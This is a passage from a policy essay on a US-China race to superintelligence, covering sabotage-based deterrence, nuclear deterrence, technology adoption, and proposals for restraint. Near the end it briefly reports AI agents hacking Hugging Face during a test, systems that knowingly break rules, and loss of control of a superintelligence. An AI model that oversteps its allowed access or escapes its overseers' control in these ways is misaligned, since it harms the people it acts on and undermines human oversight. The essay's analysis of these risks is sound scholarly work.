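As an illustration, suppose dominance is worth 100 to the racing state, the project costs 5, and sabotage stops it nine times out of ten. The state still expects to gain 10 for a cost of 5, so it races. Suppose racing also brings a 5 percent risk of a war in which the state would lose 200. That adds an expected loss of 10, so the state is better off holding back. In this example, the risk of war deters the state when sabotage alone would not have.

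Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it fails to deter. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down. Its refusal to negotiate would also confirm its hostile intentions, and its rivals could then consider "sober next steps". They do not think a state that expected all this would keep racing.

This is a fair answer if the aim is to delay a rival, since making the rival spend more is already a partial success. It is weaker as an account of stable deterrence, because the "next steps" have to be frightening enough to deter the rival when sabotage alone could not, which makes stability depend on a threat of war.

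A threat of sabotage may not be believable. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might well decide it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American nuclear threat as evidence that ambiguity deters, but if that threat deters China from attacking the power grid, it may also deter China from attacking data centres.

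They respond that norms will change. Few people now regard building an advanced AI system as an act of war, but MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threat to sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", which they think better describes the bid for dominance. Opinion may be moving the way they expect, but the first government to attack a foreign company's data centre would be acting before the norm had changed. Delaney thinks gradual escalation would help, because a country can show it is serious by starting with small cyberattacks rather than the most severe options.

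The race may also involve countries that have no hope of winning it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer disrupt or steal the leader's work. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that danger, because Russia might see a lead shared by the two countries as no better than an American one.

### Dispersed computing and better algorithms

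The claim that sabotage is easy depends on how AI companies work today. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most of the companies have lax security. The supply of the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. The chip supply matters most, because a country that loses a data centre needs new chips to rebuild it.

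Wildeford and Delaney think the delay could still be short. The victim could move its training to another site, spread it across many sites, or continue in a fortified one. It could also reassign chips from other uses. If the threatening project used a fifth of a country's AI chips and an attacker destroyed that fifth, the government could still draw on the other four-fifths, though not every data centre is suited to training. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to hit data centres that mostly serve ordinary customers, which Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to spare.

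Dispersing an AI project across many sites does more to hide it than to protect it from damage. An attack on an AI project, unlike a strike on a nuclear arsenal, can succeed even if a few targets survive. An attacker that knew of twenty sites and disabled eighteen would achieve most of its aim, but if it knew of only five, the project would continue with little interruption.

Better algorithms are a larger problem for the saboteur, because an attack on hardware leaves knowledge intact. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a company that lost two-thirds of its chips would regain its old capability in a year, even if it never replaced any. If it lost nine-tenths, it would need about two years. Recovery would probably take somewhat longer because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but replacing the lost chips would shorten it. Meanwhile,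 a rival whose chips were unharmed would have used the same advances to move ahead.

Some sabotage could slow a rival without destroying hardware. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then refuse to use the model for anything important until engineers had searched it. This would delay military use in particular, the use a rival would fear most, but a false claim would work less well the second time.

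Hendrycks and Khoja argue convincingly that fortifying or dispersing a project takes time and money that a racing company would rather spend on research, but this holds only while companies have no particular reason to expect an attack. If a government openly adopted MAIM, its rivals would have a reason. Delaney lists fortified data centres and dispersed training among the sensible policies for a country that wants to keep racing. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, the opposite strategy to MAIM, also relies on resilience. Sabotage is therefore easiest now, when no government seems alarmed enough to attempt it, and will probably become harder as the danger grows.

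The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that dispersed or fortified computing would weaken MAIM. The commenter suggests that states could agree to keep their chips in a few large, exposed sites, or that one state could threaten to attack a rival's underground data centre while it was still being built. Satellites can usually see a large excavation, so this would be a much clearer threshold than the automation of research, but it would mean threatening war over a building that did not yet contain any chips.

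## The case that arriving first would not be decisive

Governments would have little reason to threaten data centres or give up billions of dollars in chip sales if a rival reaching superintelligence first could do them only limited harm. Two separate arguments support the view that the harm would be limited. One is that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that came second. The other is that countries become powerful by using a technology widely and well, and the country that invents it often does this no better than others.

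### North Korea and the nuclear revolution

James Fearon makes the nuclear argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his September 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues. Political scientists use "nuclear revolution" to mean the change that nuclear weapons made in relations between great powers. Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought this change came more from a country's new ability to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than from the size of the explosions.

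North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and about 7 percent of that of the United States, and its economy is far smaller than either country's. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a strong ally to survive the hostility of a great power. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure without one. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not enabled it to overthrow the Kim government or even make it stop building weapons.

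North Korea is an imperfect example. Nobody invaded it in the half-century between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006 either, partly because China was its ally and partly because it could shell Seoul. But it does show how little a huge economic lead can achieve against a country that can retaliate. Economic size used to decide wars because it paid for soldiers, tanks and aircraft. Fearon concludes that even massive AI-driven growth would not give a country a meaningful advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

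Fearon compares the old conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A country that has lost its fleet can still raise its bid. How much each side cares about the prize therefore matters at least as much as whose forces are better, and AI doesn't change how much they care. In his view, this makes the invasion of a nuclear power very unlikely but doesn't rule out war. If both sides badly want something, such as control of Taiwan, the bidding could still escalate into war.

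For a country to defeat a nuclear-armed rival by force, AI would have to let it destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop almost everything they fired. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make both possible, but Fearon thinks neither is likely.

### Hundreds of steps and no rehearsal

A disarming strike has to disable submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Fearon writes of thousands of uncertain steps, involving sensors, missiles, software and people, and points out that no country could test the whole operation against the real target. He gives no reliability figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If a strike has 200 independent steps, the chance that they all work is 82 percent when each step is 99.9 percent reliable, but only 13 percent when each is 99 percent reliable.

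| Number of steps | Each 99% reliable | Each 99.9% reliable | Each 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 2,000 | almost zero | 14% | 82% |

Whether 82 percent is good enough depends on the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, gives the point at which an attacker would break even:

πV = (1 − π)D + I

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, V is the value of winning, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of the attack itself. If I is small enough to ignore, an attacker with an 82 percent chance of success breaks even when V is a little over a fifth of D. With a 13 percent chance, V would have to be about six and a half times D. Without a realistic test, an attacker might be unable to tell whether its steps were 99 or 99.9 percent reliable, and so would not know which of these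 positions it was in.

The paper uses this formula only for a nuclear standoff. Fearon rejects the paper's assumption that the first country to build AGI will dominate every other country in every field, leaving none able to retaliate.

An attacker could improve its odds with backups. Two independent weapons aimed at the same target, each 99 percent reliable, fail together only once in 10,000 times, which would bring the chance of destroying all of 200 targets back up to 98 percent. But backups don't help if both weapons go to the wrong place, so the harder problem is finding every target. An undetected submarine, which can carry a dozen or more nuclear missiles, will survive however many missiles the attacker has.

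### Decoys, coin tosses and the limits of computing

To find every target, a computer has to combine readings from sonar, satellites, radio intercepts and other sources, and work out which of them come from the same object, a task called sensor fusion. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten objects in one picture with ten in another, and about 2.4 quintillion ways to match twenty. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that a disarming nuclear strike would pose a fusion problem that no computer could solve. Fearon, who relies on the book, says more cautiously that the problem may be unsolvable.

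Computer scientists have quick methods for matching two pictures. Matching more than two is much harder, but radar systems use approximate answers to this problem every day. A problem that is impossible to solve exactly in every case can still have methods that almost always come close. That would be good enough for most military purposes, but in a disarming strike a small error could mean missing a submarine.

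The defender can also use decoys to make its missiles harder to target. If a country with 100 missile trucks adds 900 convincing decoys, the attacker has to tell them apart or aim at all 1,000.

Randomness also helps the defender. Against an opponent who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, a superintelligence would win only a third of its games. A commander can toss coins to decide which roads the missile trucks take, and an AI could not predict the result from the information it has. It could watch where the trucks went, but a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was last seen by the time a missile arrived from another continent half an hour later. The attacker would have to watch every truck constantly or have weapons close by, a job that Aschenbrenner gives to tiny drones.

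*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon, proposes a preliminary framework for such limits. Fearon cites it for the constraints that physics and computational difficulty put on AGI. His own examples include predicting next week's lottery numbers, the weather in Beijing on a particular day months ahead, and whether a war between the United States and China would turn nuclear. These outcomes depend on a vast number of small events that nobody has measured. The last example matters most to a government planning an attack, because it would have to guess how its rival would react if some of the rival's weapons survived.

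### Ways around a perfect shield

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and a fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down from an unexpected direction. With enough of these mixed with decoys, the defence would also face a sensor fusion problem. A country that feared an AI would hijack its missiles' communications could set their targets before launch, on a computer with no outside connection, and send them no further signals.

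A nuclear weapon can be delivered without a missile. Fearon suggests that a country facing a very good missile defence might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a fast nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

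These measures would preserve deterrence, but some are alarming. A government that discovered a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its cities might well treat it as an act of war. Fearon accepts that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence could be dangerous and expensive. His argument is therefore more convincing as a case that the winner of an AI race could not disarm the loser than as a case that the race would end peacefully.

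### Conventional war

Fearon concedes more about conventional war, in which an early user of advanced AI might seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. His most serious example is an attack on Taiwan in which China uses AI-improved targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the outset. He adds that an AI that could close every hole in its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors would "greatly empower conventional operations", at least for a time, though he does not know whether this is realistic.

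He guesses that once both sides had such AI, it would favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. Cyberattacks might also make commanders more cautious, because a general who suspects that the enemy has broken into his systems has less reason to trust a complicated plan.

In a Perry World House paper on AGI, the political scientist Alex Weisiger considers what speed would add in war. An AGI would certainly decide faster than human officers, and it might direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defences. But weapons do not last long near a modern front line, so an army that fights faster also runs out of them faster. Suppose it starts with 60,000 drones, loses 5,000 a day and receives 2,000 a day. After 20 days its reserve is gone, and it can use only 2,000 drones a day however quickly its AI decides. The enemy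 also has time to adapt, as both armies in Ukraine have done by countering drones with jamming and simple nets.

Better judgement has limits too. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the Allies had recognised the deception sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing German army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might identify the best option available, but that taking it would still be a gamble. He also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find.

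His points about supply and adaptation apply best to a long war. A campaign for Taiwan might be over before the attacker ran short of drones or the defender learned to counter them. An early lead in AI could therefore decide who controls Taiwan even if it could not give any country global dominance.

### Replies to the nuclear argument

Nobody can list in advance everything a superintelligence might invent, so any list of countermeasures may have a gap. Fearon compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He also argues that if AI could do anything consistent with physics, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy, he says, would be to destroy all such work everywhere. This is a good answer to people who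 want to win the race, but not to those who want to ban superintelligence, since they already agree with the conclusion. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail in one case, if one side could control the minds of chosen people before the other side could.

Deterrence might also weaken without disappearing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes three ways this could happen: autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command posts and nuclear forces, AI could help locate submarines and missiles, and AI-assisted decisions could make a major war more likely. Fearon agrees that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation, but he thinks the threatened country would respond and that leaders would rarely consider a deliberate first strike worth the risk.

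The response might come too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI kept finding new weaknesses in these submarines, designers might not be able to fix them fast enough. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies could not hunt them. But no submarine could sail from the sea to Baikal or Qinghai, so Russia and China would have to assemble new ones on the shore. A country could put more bombers in the air and more missile trucks on the road within days, though in a crisis this might look like preparation for an attack.

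Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the danger comes from a large lead. That is plausible, because a country with AI as good as its rival's could use it to hide its forces and plant false signals. Fearon answers that many of the best countermeasures, such as decoys, mobile launchers and coin tosses, need no advanced AI. But a government has to take the threat seriously early enough to use them.

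Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of an AI-enabled first strike may be unjustified, but think they could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Leaders would have to decide quickly while coping with a flood of AI-generated data, some of it perhaps planted by a third country. Fearon also thinks mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

Another reply is that an attacker could leave the submarines alone and disable the networks that carry the order to fire. Fearon would protect these networks by physically separating their computers more rigorously from outside networks (air-gapping) and by using random codes that only the sender and receiver hold on paper. He adds that damage to communications would usually be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered.

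Cyberattacks can cross air gaps. The Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection. Such operations need rare skills, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have had so little strategic effect. He expects AI to ease the shortage. That would make large cyberattacks more likely but would not make their damage last, so Fearon's point about recovery still holds.

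The strongest objection to Fearon's argument is that, even if he is right about nuclear weapons, a country could lose a great deal without ever facing a demand worth a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then broke up. Its decline took decades and had many domestic causes, but AI-driven growth might leave a rival behind much faster. Few leaders in Washington or Beijing would be content with North Korea's position, secure from invasion but poor and with little influence abroad.

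Fearon answers part of this by arguing that a nuclear power can resist extortion over anything it considers vital. He also doubts that AI could bring whole populations round to a single view, and expects AI propaganda to cause more distrust and division instead. Weisiger thinks it might even strengthen resistance, since people would dismiss any message that suited the enemy as the work of an AGI. Even if they are right, a much richer country could still outbid its rival for allies and markets.

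### What this leaves for delay

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that if AI undermined deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled" in its ability to threaten and dominate others. If deterrence holds, a rival has much less to gain by arriving first, and the more dangerous ways of slowing that rival become hard to justify.

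Under the illustrative numbers used earlier, a military strike on a rival's AI was worthwhile only if the chance that arriving first would be decisive was above 50 percent. A leader who thought Fearon was 80 percent likely to be right could not put that chance above 20 percent. The strike would also be a bid in the nuclear auction, and the rival might care more than the attacker about the data centres at stake. Fearon sees no case for either preemptive attacks or intensive arms racing.

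Less drastic ways of delaying a rival remain reasonable. Fearon says a defender facing AI-improved conventional weapons would benefit from time to build and adjust. Export controls that held China back for two years could give the United States time to make its Pacific bases harder to hit. A government worried mainly about a rival's economic growth would usually have years to see it happening, so it would have little excuse for bombing the rival.

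### Invention and adoption

The argument about adoption also applies to non-nuclear weapons. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan worked out how to fight a naval war with them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses carriers as a major example to argue that a country's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much the armed forces have to reorganise. A navy that wanted carriers had to pay for ships and aircraft, train people to work on a flight deck, and give pilots some of the authority that battleship officers had held.

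Horowitz thinks arriving first can be an advantage. When an innovation is expensive and disruptive, few rivals can copy it, so whoever masters it early keeps the advantage for longer, whereas cheap and easy innovations spread quickly. Frontier AI is a mixture, because it is very expensive to train but costs much less to use, and armed forces may find it very hard to reorganise around. By this reasoning, the lasting advantage would go to the first armed forces to reorganise, which might not belong to the country that trained the first AGI.

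Fearon argues that putting an AGI's designs into service takes thousands of small decisions in organisations whose members want different things. He thinks the most important military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that a country's ability to do this probably depends more on its government and society than on the AI.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes the economic version of this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which keep improving and are useful in most industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most scientifically advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to how widely American industry adopted machine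 tools and mass production, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers.

Ding has also compared AI competition to a sprint followed by a marathon (Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*). The sprint ends when someone builds sufficiently advanced AI. The marathon is spreading it through the economy, and the benefits build up along the way. Jackson, a RAND researcher, adds that accidents and misuse will reduce those benefits, so a country that handles them well could overtake one that started earlier.

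Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 30 of them to accidents. A rival that starts two years later also gains 100 a year but loses only 10. The rival's total overtakes the leader's after nine years. Jackson's point holds if both countries can keep competing that long, but not if the leader can do something irreversible in the first two years.

### Five races and 950 drones

Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China. Four are to build AGI, to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to use it throughout the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid. They list several American weaknesses, including that security agencies do not get early access to the latest models and are slow to buy new technology. China installs more industrial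 robots than any other country, and some of its factories run around the clock without workers. It also offers subsidised AI systems to developing countries that American companies tend to neglect.

Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* illustrates the gap in spending between the two countries. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. If computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered, the United States would have the decisive advantage. But Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, considers the ability to deploy AI at scale the deciding factor.

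Robot counts are only indirect evidence for this view, because most factory robots repeat a few movements and need no frontier AI. The counts show that China has been good at adopting an earlier kind of automation. China may be equally good at adopting AGI, but an AI that mostly replaces office workers could suit the American economy better.

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of large numbers of weapons, deception, resilience to cyberattack, and "mission command", in which junior officers decide for themselves how to carry out an order. Using AI this way might require important changes to how American forces have traditionally operated.

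ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes one of the report's scenarios, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. Lanchester's square law, the best-known form of the mathematics behind this, dates from the First World War. It defines a force's strength as the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. By this rule, 950 simple drones are about an even match for 300 drones that are each ten times as effective. The rule assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone, which is rarely true in a real battle, but it suggests how a country with better AI could lose to one that can manufacture more weapons.

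### AI that speeds its own adoption

People had to learn how to use earlier technologies and redesign factories around them, but an advanced AI could plan its own introduction, rewrite old software and train the staff. Aschenbrenner expects "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that a company could take on much like new employees, without reorganising itself first. If he is right, the diffusion process Ding describes might be much shorter for AI than it was for electricity.

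Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* raises a related problem for countries such as India and Japan, which hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal warns that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the gap between these countries and the leaders could become too wide to close. Adopting AI well would then do little to make up for this, because the AI they adopted would be far inferior to the leaders' own.

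Armed forces can take up AI quickly when they are fighting. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help plan operations. The tools summarised intelligence, helped rank targets and assembled strike plans. But they sped up work that officers already did, in a military that already had the aircraft and missiles to carry out the strikes.

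AI would take longer to transform the weapons themselves. Suppose a new drone takes two years to design, and building factories, running tests and training soldiers takes another three. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would still be 3.2 years. AI could bring it below one year only by speeding up the construction and training as well, which would probably require capable robots and a government willing to override objections.

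A cyberattack needs no factory, so a country could launch one almost as soon as its AI had written the code. The adoption argument is therefore weak for a sudden attack on computer networks. It is much stronger for the slower routes to dominance, which depend on robot factories, missile interceptors and vast numbers of drones.

### Delay when adoption decides

If adoption matters most, delaying a rival's AGI by a year or two achieves less. Suppose the United States reaches AGI two years before China but takes eight years to spread it through its economy, while China takes five. China would finish in the seventh year and the United States in the eighth. Export controls that delayed China's AGI by another two years would put the United States a year ahead, but so would cutting American adoption from eight years to six. Faster adoption would give China no grievance and would bring the United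 States the benefits of AI sooner. It might be harder politically, since it would mean changing how the Pentagon buys technology and helping workers who lose their jobs.

A government could instead try to slow its rival's adoption of AI, but it would have to interfere with much ordinary commerce, including trade in industrial robots and business software. China makes many of these products itself and can run freely available models, so the United States has less leverage over adoption than over the training of frontier models. Chip controls slow adoption somewhat, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it. Kahl and Mitre's support for strict controls is therefore consistent with their doubt that the first mover's advantage will be decisive.

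The argument does weaken the case for going much further. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions an American strategy of accelerating as fast as possible while denying China as many chips as possible, which is based on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will win a permanent advantage. If most of the advantage comes later, from years of adoption, both acceleration and chip denial are less urgent than they seem.

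Slow adoption would also make preventive war less likely. Power would shift gradually, leaving time for the concessions that keep the peace in Powell's model. The declining state would have years to see whether AI was changing its rival's factories and armed forces before it had to consider an attack.

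## The case for restraint, agreed limits or resilience instead

Export controls and sabotage let a government slow a rival while remaining free to build the same technology itself. That makes sense only if the government's own project is much less dangerous than the rival's, and several writers doubt that it is. Some want both countries to hold back. Others want the leading country to prove that it won't use its lead to dominate anyone, or to prepare to withstand advanced AI no matter who builds it first.

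### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted to imitate for AGI. They grant that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. Anyone who accepts these assumptions, they argue, should expect a race to end badly, because the winner would have to get past three dangers.

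The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this:

- Its rivals might not realise what was at stake. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
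- It might keep the project secret. But the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, which other countries would notice.
- China might hold off because it thought it could win. But then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the work, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

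The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the government that built it. The advantage would have to come from very fast improvement, since slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Fast improvement also leaves researchers less time to work out how to control each new system.

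The third danger is that the company, official or agency controlling the AI would have the same advantage over the rest of its own country, which would make a coup much easier. Even if the United States won the race in the name of liberal democracy, it might lose its own democracy as a result. China's leaders have a similar reason to worry, because they would have to trust whoever ran the system.

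The weakest step is the claim that a country has no reason to race against an unaware rival. A government might expect its rival to recognize the importance of superintelligence in five years and want to build it before then. This is plausible if, as Rendall and colleagues think, most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. The argument about war is also weaker if the rival doubts that an attack would work. The other two dangers don't depend on what the rival does, so they would remain even if the leading country finished unopposed.

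### Which game the rivals are playing

Supporters of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers turn this into a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs to one country are as follows:

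| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual way, the table in their paper has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice in every case. Their text makes the intended order clear.)

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be "far from perfect" and still good enough.

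In another, less encouraging example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. So it goes ahead. An agreement would change its decision only if it brought China's chance below 10 percent. If American leaders put their own risk at 1 percent, the agreement would have to be more than 99 percent reliable. Imperfect verification is therefore enough for a government that already fears its own project, but a more optimistic government would still be tempted to race.

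Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies* also suggests that cooperation can become possible when both countries share dangers, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals. The paper's earlier models, which leave out these dangers, favor rivalry.

Katzke and Futerman appeal only to national self-interest. Cibralic's *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) argues on moral grounds that leaders may put their own citizens first, but only when choosing among strategies that respect a limit on catastrophic and irreversible risk to everyone. A government that accepted this might have to reject the 10 percent gamble without weighing it against the danger from China. Few leaders would find that easy if they expected China to gamble anyway.

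### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Being overtaken is a risk partly because racing may create the competitor it is meant to beat. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's public behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't racing, since a government racing in secret would also deny it. But Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests that it isn't.

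Apart from preventive attacks, Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would push armed forces to automate more decisions, perhaps including launching nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances against this. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might still find automation attractive, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

On control, Rendall and colleagues point out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely. They argue that present systems knowingly break rules, citing among other evidence a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. They also warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent,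 there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so restraint by Washington and Beijing alone would not be enough in the long run.

*Against racing to AGI*, which two of the same three authors wrote in 2025, counts slowing one's competitors as part of racing. It adds two less dramatic dangers. A rapid series of disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each did exactly what their users wanted. The dangers rest on different assumptions, so refuting one does little to refute the others. The paper concedes that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argues that a government can influence whether its opponent does.

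Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a good argument for speed. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may need them as assistants, so slowing AI could slow safety research too. A slowdown would help most once such models existed, because researchers could then study one generation before anyone built the next.

Governments could share safety research without agreeing to slow down. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share AI safety methods in a similar way. But unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

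### Promising not to use a lead

A country that refuses to slow down could still try to convince its rivals that it will not destroy or subjugate them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this threat "trampling" and ask how the United States might reassure its rivals. They see two obstacles. Penalties for breaking a promise of restraint may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and strong. The country's intentions can also change, because voters elect a new government or because power changes the people who hold it.

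A promise backed by a penalty is believable only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and put the harm from a ruined reputation at 20, it would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, and attack. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from not being attacked early, and so has even more reason to spend it.

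The table summarises the main measures that Patell and Guest examine. The last three are speculative and far outside normal security policy.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | A dominant country may no longer care |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | They would be less likely to order an attack | They may leave office or change their minds |
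| Writing respect for sovereignty into AI models' rules | The models would refuse to help trample anyone | Users can often get around refusals, and outsiders can't easily check |
| Chips that prevent models from gaining certain abilities | The models could not design the most threatening weapons | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president would find it harder to attack alone | A very short attack might escape the law |
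| Keeping many AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if America attacked | The loss might be too small to deter, and America might take the chips back |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They would be useless for a first strike | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and either side might fool their sensors |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | The attacker would punish itself | A rival might fake the trigger |

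Keeping chips abroad is the most interesting of the speculative ideas. The United States could still use them remotely for ordinary work, so it would not have to set a date for their return, after which it would be free to attack. But this would give a foreign government the power to cripple part of the American AI industry, which almost no American politician would accept today.

Even changes to the law can backfire. Patell and Guest suggest more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but admit that announcing the change could lead others to think such weapons were on the way.

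Probably none of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain. Suppose, as an invented example, that Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 20 percent chance that the United States would then trample China. Together these give a 3 percent chance of being trampled. If China would attack only when that chance was above 2 percent, halving the last figure to 10 percent would lower the total to 1.5 percent and prevent the attack. Several weak measures might achieve this together, and they would need to last only until China caught up.

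But restraint is hard to combine with trying to slow the rival. A government that withholds chips to protect its lead will have trouble convincing anyone that it doesn't intend to use that lead. Restraint also does nothing about loss of control.

### Riding out the race

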